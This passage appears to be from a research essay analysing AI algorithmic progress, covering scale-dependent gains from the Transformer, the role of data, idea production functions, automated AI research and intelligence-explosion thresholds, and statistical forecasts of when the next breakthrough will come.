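Dividing by the Transformer's computation leaves a gain proportional to that computation raised to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in computation makes the gain about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating to typical 2017 computing budgets gives a gain of about 77.

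The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide computation between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the network. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow equally. The Kaplan rule works reasonably well at the scales where his team tested it, but wastes more and more computation at larger scales.

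Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all their results to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and estimated a total 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budget | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |

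The first two rows make up the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to two scale-dependent innovations, but it may be more accurate to count them as one. Their LSTM baseline already splits its computation optimally between model size and training data, while their early Transformer follows the less efficient Kaplan rule. Switching to the Chinchilla rule only removes that disadvantage, so the two rows together measure the difference between a well-scaled LSTM and a well-scaled early Transformer. It is also unclear how many developers ever followed the Kaplan rule.

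### Why one invention can look like steady progress

If an invention's gain grows with computation, the invention keeps adding to progress for as long as computing budgets rise. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With the exponents above, that growth increases the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 73 percent a year, without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 63 percent using their full set of curves. On a chart of efficiency against time, this growing advantage looks like a regular stream of discoveries.

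A forecast based on such a chart depends on spending. If computation only doubled each year, the same calculation would give 31 percent, and if it stopped growing, the increase would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress considerably. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, treating scale dependence as only weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress.

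The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more computation than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year. But they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every word, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. The comparison with ordinary Transformers is the relevant one for planning the next system, because nobody building a system today would otherwise use an LSTM.

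Scale dependence also makes large inventions harder to recognise early. With about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the changes together give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement from a decade of Moore's law (the doubling of computer hardware's power every two years). A laboratory with a small budget could reasonably have concluded that the Transformer was a modest improvement. An idea that looks slightly worse than current methods in a small test might even be better at full size.

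### How reliable the reconstruction is

By a standard rule of thumb, the largest Transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so extrapolating to it magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the curves fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, where they had measurements, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they did not. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their large share is better supported than the total of 3,360.

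The exponents also depend on how well each network was tuned. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one, but they accept that a more thorough search might improve the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. An earlier estimate they cite put the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 at around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, somewhat below their own 77 for 2017 budgets.

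The reconstruction ends in 2023 and covers only the computation used in initial training. It leaves out instruction training, which made language models more useful without reducing the computation needed for initial training, and reasoning models, which other researchers have estimated to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. The 88 percent figure therefore excludes two of the four breakthroughs usually listed for the period since 2010.

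### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data themselves, and the statistical method of Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better algorithms. This omission could be serious because, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data quality.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of better models. The experiment changes the model recipe from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, a much later open model. It also replaces a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, with a 2025 collection drawn from the whole web. The makers of the newer collection trained a separate program to predict which texts would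 improve a model. Data accounted for most of the improvement, but the article says it would be naive to conclude that model work mattered much less.

This result is compatible with a dominant role for the Transformer, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. It also fits the finding that the later components Gundlach and colleagues tested made little difference. The results conflict on the size of the data effect. Gundlach and colleagues allow at most a factor of three, based on a comparison in which most older web collections were within that range of one another, but one newer collection in the same comparison showed a factor of ten. If the higher figure is typical, the Transformer's share of the total is smaller than 72 percent. It is also unclear whether better data counts as one large step or many small ones, since filtering, extraction and selection all improved over the same years.

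### Steps in other algorithms and technologies

Computer scientists have a longer record of improvement in conventional algorithms, such as those for sorting a list. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) describes a study by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. For large problems, 43 percent of the families improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law, and 14 percent improved far faster. The gains usually came in large, infrequent steps.

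*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson's working version of the study, covers 128 algorithm families and gives more detail. Just under half of the families hardly improved. The average family had 1.4 improvements after its first algorithm, and the value of an improvement depended on the size of the problem. For example, a simple sorting method needs about n² operations to sort n items, while a better one needs about n log n, which makes it about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Across all families, the median rate of improvement was 6 percent a year for problems of size one thousand and 28 percent for those of size one billion.

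This is the closest parallel to the Transformer's growing advantage, but it is weaker evidence that progress in general comes in large steps. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it changed how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. That rule excludes small steps, such as a new version that is 40 percent faster at every size, and most of the changes in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations are of that kind.

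AI Impacts, which found that AlexNet was a jump of only a few years, applied the same test to 38 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly advanced a trend by more than a century at its previous pace. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, when earlier explosives had reached only about twice the power of TNT. On average, such jumps supplied 14 percent of all progress in a trend, or 38 percent in trends that had at least one. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so these figures are probably too high for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a substantial jump.

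### The case for small steps

People who think innovation proceeds in small steps argue that most of its value comes from many modest improvements, and that there is no obvious reason for AI research to be different. A single large success is weak evidence against this view, because a process made up mostly of small steps will still produce a large one occasionally. Supporters of this view also point to citations. If AI advanced in unusually large steps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations, but citations are distributed in much the same way across disciplines.

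One reply is that citations may reflect only how papers rank in importance. The best paper of the year could attract the same attention whether it was two or a hundred times as useful as the next best. Another is that small improvements can have no visible effect until someone combines them. The advances that led to the nuclear bomb did not change the power of available explosives until the finished weapon raised it more than a thousandfold.

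Conversely, gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. Aircraft gained speed and range over many years, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly the whole distance. When they did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. A jump in a trend is therefore poor evidence of a single large invention, unless the forecaster also knows how the technology was progressing before it could affect the record.

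### Which findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. AI Impacts looked for sudden changes in the best result over time, whereas a compute-equivalent gain holds the result fixed and compares the compute needed to reach it. An invention whose advantage grows with scale can be very large by the second measure without causing a jump in the first, so a smooth benchmark trend is compatible with one dominant invention. Such an invention would make the trend steeper, which is a common pattern in Grace's data, where 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply had at least one such change that coincided with a jump.

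Agreement between estimates can be equally misleading, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published halving times. Two of them, 8 and 6 months, are for the cost of training a model, and the third, 7.5 months, is for the cost of using one. The article accepts only the third and attributes it mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

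The totals of 22,000 and 3,360 don't clearly conflict. Gundlach and colleagues treat the larger figure as covering 2012 to 2023, although Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. A halving every eight months would give about 93,000 over the full eleven years. But the confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months, so the total could be anywhere from about 700 to almost 90 million, a range that includes 3,360.

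Ho and colleagues attribute 20 percent of progress to the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Much of the difference probably comes from their assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer cut loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, so any advantage that grew with computation would have appeared in their data as general progress over time.

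Training larger LSTMs would directly test whether the Transformer's advantage over them grows with computation. The exponents of Gundlach and colleagues imply that the advantage becomes about six times larger when the Transformer's computation rises a hundredfold. In the model of Ho and colleagues, it rises only from 6.6 to 7.2 between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

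## Why more research does not bring proportionally more breakthroughs

The number of people doing AI research has grown far faster than the number of breakthroughs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies rose two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The short lists of breakthroughs contain only three or four since 2010, and they show no sign that the rate now doubles every year. Economists explain this pattern with an equation that also gives the conditions under which it would end.

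### The idea production function

An idea production function describes how the growth of knowledge depends on research effort, E (for example, the number of researchers), and the existing stock of knowledge, A. In AI, A usually stands for the efficiency or quality of the best software. In the simplest version, every researcher adds the same amount of knowledge each year, so twice as many researchers make twice as much progress.

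That version ignores duplication. Researchers sometimes repeat each other's work, and some problems are hard to divide among many people. Economists allow for this by replacing E with E<sup>λ</sup>. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. (This λ has nothing to do with the arrival rate of breakthroughs, for which mathematicians use the same letter.)

Existing knowledge also affects the pace. Earlier results help researchers find new ones, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first. The factor A<sup>1−β</sup> expresses the net effect, which gives the full function, leaving out a constant that depends on the units:

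$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year. If β is one, they add a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is greater than one, the amount they add each year also shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing g<sub>A</sub> for the growth rate of knowledge and g<sub>E</sub> for that of effort, the condition is

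$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Steady growth in knowledge therefore requires exponential growth in effort whenever β is above zero. The table shows a hypothetical field with λ = 1 and β = 2, in which every doubling of knowledge takes four times as many researchers as the last. It starts with 100 researchers and one unit of knowledge, growing at a rate that would double it in a decade.

| Decade | Knowledge with 100 researchers throughout | Knowledge if researchers double each decade | Knowledge if researchers quadruple each decade |
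|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 16.0 |

In the last column, the field grows from 100 researchers to 25,600, a 256-fold increase, but knowledge is growing no faster at the end than at the beginning. If each breakthrough multiplies knowledge by the same factor, breakthroughs also happen no more often than at the beginning. Without the extra researchers, they would by then happen less than a sixth as often.

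### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extended the finding beyond the United States.

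These figures also give a rough value for λ/β. Chip density that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. Since that pace held steady, research effort must have grown about as fast as productivity fell, or 6.8 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives a λ/β of about five. Although chip research got harder, each 1 percent increase in effort still came with about a 5 percent increase in density.

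Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* criticizes Bloom and colleagues for using exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add about 32 million times as much density as the first, which unsurprisingly takes more people. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity has risen more than a millionfold.

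This objection is more about the word "harder" than about the data. It implies that we should expect β in the production function to be above zero. A forecaster still needs to know how much effort the next doubling will take, because compute-equivalent gains multiply, as chip densities do.

AI research seems to follow the same pattern, but much faster. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Under these assumptions, research productivity falls by two-thirds a year, because efficiency grows at the same rate each year while effort triples, and λ/β is about one. Both inputs are uncertain, and the efficiency estimate mostly covers years before the recent hiring.

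### Declining disruptiveness

Citations provide a different kind of evidence. The disruption index measures whether later researchers treat a paper as a replacement for the work it cites. *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* gives the formula as

$$DI=\frac{N_F-N_B}{N_F+N_B+N_R}$$

N<sub>F</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N<sub>B</sub> the number that cite both, and N<sub>R</sub> the number that cite only the references. An index of 1 means that the paper has entirely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that every later paper cites it together with them. If 70 later papers cite only the paper, 30 cite both and 100 cite only the references, the index is 40/200, or 0.2.

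*In search of innovative potential* reports that Park and colleagues applied a disruptiveness index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and found that average disruptiveness had declined in all disciplines since the Second World War. One proposed explanation is that earlier researchers had already made the easy discoveries. Another is that researchers now have to study longer to reach the frontier of their field.

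*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to faults in the data, which may explain part of it. If a database has no references for a paper, N<sub>B</sub> and N<sub>R</sub> are both zero, and the paper gets the index's maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. If older papers are more likely to lack reference lists, past research will look more disruptive than it was.

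Disruption scores also do not measure importance. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* finds that the most-cited papers in computer science and physics tend to be less disruptive, especially in recent decades. A breakthrough scores low if later authors keep citing the work it built on, however much it changed the field. The average score can also fall even if the number of disruptive papers does not, because researchers publish more papers of other kinds. The index is therefore weak evidence about how often breakthroughs happen, whereas chip research allows a direct comparison of effort and output.

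### Concentration in computer science since 2017

The production function includes the number of researchers but not what they work on. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues published an analysis of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue that what researchers work on matters, because a large field concentrated on one method explores less than its size suggests. In the formula, this crowding would act like a lower λ.

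To measure how concentrated attention was, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated the Gini coefficient of the keywords for each year. The coefficient is zero if all keywords are equally common and approaches one if a few account for nearly all uses. It stayed flat until 2017, even through the deep learning boom that began in 2012, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. Over those eight years, AI's share of computer science publications grew from 40 percent to over 55 percent.

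Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors, labelling each by the area in which they published most in a given year: AI, systems or theory. Of the 918,862 changes of label since 1990, 53.8 percent were moves into AI. Researchers who alternated between two areas are counted each time they switched. The other 46.2 percent of moves include all departures from AI, so the net gain could be as low as 7.6 percent of moves, although AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year.

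Lu and colleagues find that the probability of moving into AI peaks at an age of 31.8, where they define age as the number of years since an author's first publication. By that definition, the researchers most likely to move have been publishing for about three decades, though Lu and colleagues describe the typical mover as mid-career.

In a further 73,089 peer reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 between 2017 and 2025, at both AI and other conferences. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences now struggle to match papers with experts. But only one conference in the sample covers the whole period, and nearly all the others enter in 2021 or later, so some of the fall may come from the changing mix of conferences.

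### The rise and fall of active ideas

The study's central claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would need. To test this, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun qualifies in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. An idea is born when its noun first qualifies, dies after three years without qualifying, and can later revive.

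The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. After each breakthrough, the total number of active ideas grew along a logistic curve with a higher ceiling than before, then fell below the curve. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. The number has begun to fall again since 2022, but Lu and colleagues say there are too few years of data for a definite claim.

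Nouns are an imperfect substitute for ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary nouns long before 2017, so the Transformer might not have counted as a new idea, while the name of a minor product could have. Using phrases instead of single nouns gave similar results, so the choice between them is less of a concern. Neither approach shows whether two terms refer to the same method.

The small number of cycles is a bigger problem. Lu and colleagues count three breakthroughs, but they fit their curves to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017. Only the last two periods follow a breakthrough, so the claim that stronger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas faster depends on a single comparison. Each curve also has six adjustable numbers, including the ceiling, the year the decline starts and its speed. The years from 2012 to 2017 provide only six annual counts, and a curve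 with six adjustable numbers could fit almost any six counts.

The latest downturn is even less certain, because a noun counts only if it recurs the following year, and the data end in December 2025. The record for 2025 is therefore incomplete, and some of the apparent decline could disappear once the 2026 papers are available.

The study does not measure whether concentration delays the next breakthrough. On Alexander's and Freethink's lists, RLHF and reasoning both came after attention had narrowed, and the gaps between breakthroughs did not grow. Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on a successful method can be efficient, but they worry about what is left for the next method. A few years of data cannot settle that concern.

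The researchers found similar waves in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy (a way of imaging frozen molecules) and after AlphaFold (an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins). After AlphaFold, the number of active ideas grew much more than the number of new ones, probably because AlphaFold revived old problems that researchers had nearly abandoned. This complicates their argument, because it shows that a breakthrough can restore variety as well as reduce it.

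Lu and colleagues also warn that reciprocal reviewing, a common conference policy that requires authors who submit more papers to review more, could make the narrowing worse. In a simulation of 100 scientists, the policy gave the five most prolific more influence and shifted the accepted papers towards their tastes. The simulation assumes that distance from a reviewer's taste counts against a paper several times as much as the same distance from its author's expertise, so it illustrates how the effect could arise but does not estimate its size.

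### AI as a method of invention

The argument for diminishing returns changes if AI systems do the research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions that raise productivity once, such as the light bulb, from those that make research more efficient, such as the compound microscope. It calls the second kind "inventions of methods of invention" and finds substantial evidence that generative AI is one.

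In the production function, a better microscope works like a one-time increase in research effort. Knowledge grows faster for a while, but as the stock of knowledge, A, rises, the growth rate falls back unless effort keeps increasing. AI could be different because progress in AI research improves the AI systems that do the research. Effort would then grow along with knowledge, without anyone hiring more people.

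*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, works out the case of full automation. Its more than 20 authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They assume that the number of computers stays fixed and that AI systems do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the production function gives

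$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is another constant. The growth rate is now cA<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with A if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show that the threshold is the same in a version where improvements arrive at random times.

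Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion, because productivity falls whenever β is above zero. The chip figures imply an r of about five, but that value is not directly comparable with r for a software explosion. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which buys equipment as well as labour, whereas a software explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of computers.

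### How uncertain the threshold is

Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

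The result depends heavily on λ. If λ were 0.80 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take 16 percent longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about six and a half years. The data can hardly rule this out. The 90 percent intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third lies entirely above 1.

The estimated λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, whereas duplicated work should make progress less than double. The estimate probably includes some of the effect of computing power, which grew at the same time as the workforce. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upwards, particularly if innovations such as the Transformer only help when more computation is available.

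Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out progress in post-training, and more capable AI researchers may contribute more than a larger number of mediocre ones. The estimates also use the number of authors who publish in an area as a measure of how many researchers work in it, which could bias r in either direction. Even if r exceeds 1 at first, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

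A single r may also not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns from running AI systems more cheaply from the returns from making them more capable. In its model, an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the cost of running it.

### Evidence from AI companies

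AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research they automate. The table lists figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, as relayed by Chan, Cunningham, Li and their colleagues.

| Company | Measure | Change or level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI systems' share of approved code | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
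| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computation used for internal coding | Hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents per human workday | 3.1 workdays in mid-August 2026 |

All five indicate rapid automation, but none of them measures E. An agent that runs for three workdays may accomplish less than a person does in one, and more lines of code may not lead to more discoveries. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's own report mentions the effect of increased computation and the continuing need for human direction. Fast progress would not establish that feedback is self-sustaining either, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that capabilities can grow rapidly without such feedback, and that it can exist while growth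 is still slow.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly, without assuming full automation. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of people and the amount of computation stayed fixed. Three factors, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the same ratio as λ/β but covers all research inputs
- the response of research effort to better AI
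- the response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms

They set the first factor at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

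The actual effect appears to be smaller than 15 percent a point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is itself very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent a point.

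The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold annual progress across the whole development process. If that figure is right and effort grows at the same rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent. The fourfold survey estimate would then pass the threshold, but a twofold gain would not. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding computation suggests that research effort now grows faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower the return again. They also expect each extra point to bring a larger benefit as models improve, so an average over the 16 points probably understates the current benefit per point.

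### Bottlenecks

Computation may limit how much AI speeds up its own development, even if AI systems can replace researchers. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computation for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Additional automated researchers would compete for the same machines. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computation as training runs grow. It is unknown whether they do, because small experiments can sometimes predict what will work at full size.

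Time is another constraint, since a large training run can take three months or more. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in further research prevents their model from reaching infinity in finite time, though growth can still speed up greatly.

Automation may also help with only some kinds of research. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computation, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computation to 55% of the original, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making the process a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and no further improvement to it can take the gain beyond 2. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

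They expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and to help less with new designs. They also find it plausible that AI agents will improve algorithms quickly but remain less effective at making major breakthroughs. If so, automated research would at first speed up incremental improvements without making breakthroughs much more frequent. They add that these faster improvements could themselves lead to a breakthrough, such as a much more efficient way for models to learn while in use.

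## Estimating the wait for the next breakthrough

Automated research may speed up small improvements well before it makes breakthroughs more frequent, so past breakthroughs are still the main evidence on how long the next one will take. Lu and colleagues count only three in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026: AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models. Based on those three events, common forecasting models give a 46 to 72 percent chance of another within five years. The models differ in how they treat the event that starts the 14-year period and in their prior assumptions about how often breakthroughs occur.

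### A known, constant rate

The simplest approach is to treat the observed rate as the true one. Three events in 14 years is 0.214 a year, so a forecaster expects 0.214 × 5 = 1.07 events in the next five years. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of none is e<sup>−1.07</sup>, or 34 percent, which leaves a 66 percent chance of at least one.

If we leave out AlexNet because it marks the start of the window, there are two breakthroughs in 14 years. That is a rate of 0.143 a year, or an expected 0.71 in five years. The chance of at least one breakthrough in five years falls to 51 percent, and the median wait (ln 2 divided by the rate) rises from 3.2 years to 4.9.

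### An uncertain rate

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A rate of one breakthrough per decade would produce exactly two in 14 years about 24 percent of the time, and a rate of three per decade would do so about 13 percent of the time. A Bayesian forecaster therefore starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate, and then raises the probability of the rates that best predict the data.

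In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) use a prior proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the arrival rate. This prior is scale-invariant, so the forecast is the same whether the forecaster measures time in months or years. It gives a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a year the same weight as one between 0.1 and 1.

If a forecaster counts k events in T years, the probability of that record under a rate λ is proportional to λ<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−λT</sup>. Multiplying by the prior, 1/λ, gives the updated weight on each rate, λ<sup>k−1</sup>e<sup>−λT</sup>. Statisticians call this shape a gamma distribution, hence the name gamma-Poisson for the whole model. Under any single rate, the chance of no event in the next t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Averaging that over all the weighted rates gives

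$$P(\text{none in } t)=\frac{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda (T+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}=\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{k}$$

The last step works because each integral is proportional to 1/aᵏ, where a is the number multiplying λ in the exponent. That number is T + t in the numerator and T in the denominator.

With all three events, the chance of no breakthrough in five years is (14/19)<sup>3</sup>, or 40 percent, so the chance of at least one is 60 percent. Without AlexNet, the chance of at least one is 1 − (14/19)<sup>2</sup>, or 46 percent. The estimate depends on the number of events and the length of the window, not on the exact dates inside it.

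Both figures are about five points lower than under a known rate, although the average rate is the same. The data are consistent with very low rates, which account for a large share of the long waits. With two events, the central 90 percent of the distribution runs from 0.25 to 3.4 breakthroughs per decade. The difference is negligible for next year and grows with the horizon.

| Years ahead | Chance of at least one, known rate of 2 in 14 years | Chance of at least one, uncertain rate |
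|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 | 76% | 66% |
| 20 | 94% | 83% |

When the rate is uncertain, the median wait is 5.8 years and the mean is 14 years. A forecaster who quotes an "expected" wait from this model should say whether it is the median or the mean.

### Lindy's law

With k = 1 the formula becomes T/(T + t), which equals one half when t = T. So after nine years of waiting, there is an even chance of waiting at least nine more. This is an exact form of Lindy's law, and it holds because each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate is low. After nine such years the implied chance of a breakthrough is about 11 percent a year, and after 18 it is half that.

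Using k = 1 requires an extra assumption. If a forecaster looks only at the time since the last breakthrough, the window contains no events except the one that opens it. Leaving that one out makes k = 0, and the formula then gives a 100 percent chance that there will never be another breakthrough. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one "virtual success", an imaginary event that makes very low rates less likely. They note that assuming an observer is equally likely to be looking at any moment gives the same result. In their example, a forecaster who knows only that Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more was seven years ago would put the chance of another within the next 7.5 years at 7.5/14.5, or 52 percent.

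In May 2026, Alexander used Lindy's law in Astral Codex Ten to answer people who think human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The Transformer was nine years old, so he put the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance at nine more years. The 25th percentile is the time t at which the chance of no breakthrough is still three quarters, and solving 9/(9 + t) = 3/4 gives three years. Deep learning was 16 years old by his dating, which gives a median of 16 years for an advance of that size and a 25th percentile of a little over five.

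The arithmetic is right, but he does not work out the long upper tail of the same curve. The 75th percentile is 27 years and the 90th is 81. The mean is infinite, so "nine more years" can only be a median.

Alexander also calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to it, but his own list of landmarks only partly supports this. The law uses one gap between landmarks and discards the others. Extending the window back to deep learning in 2010, while keeping the virtual success, gives k = 2 and T = 16, with a median of 6.6 years. Extending it to the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 gives k = 3 and T = 59, with a median of 15 years. Nine years is therefore an upper bound only if the decades before 2010 are a poor guide to the present, which assumes that the rate of breakthroughs has changed. The 25th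 percentiles of these two versions are 2.5 and six years, so his main point, that a large advance could plausibly come within a few years, is better supported than the upper bound.

The law also performs badly just after a breakthrough. In 2018, one year after the Transformer, it would have given a median wait of one more year and an 89 percent chance of an equally large advance by 2026. According to Alexander, none came. One miss is weak evidence, but Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule whenever the forecast period is much longer than the observation period.

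Toby Ord's work, quoted in *The Lindy effect*, separates two easily confused claims. The empirical claim is that things that have lasted longer will last longer still. The other is that rational estimates can follow Lindy's law even when the world does not. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, the nine years since the Transformer have no effect on the remaining wait, and the law reflects only the forecaster's ignorance of that rate. Ord finds the Lindy estimate a good starting point for someone with little information, and perhaps the best possible one for someone who knows only the current age, but Alexander had more information than that.

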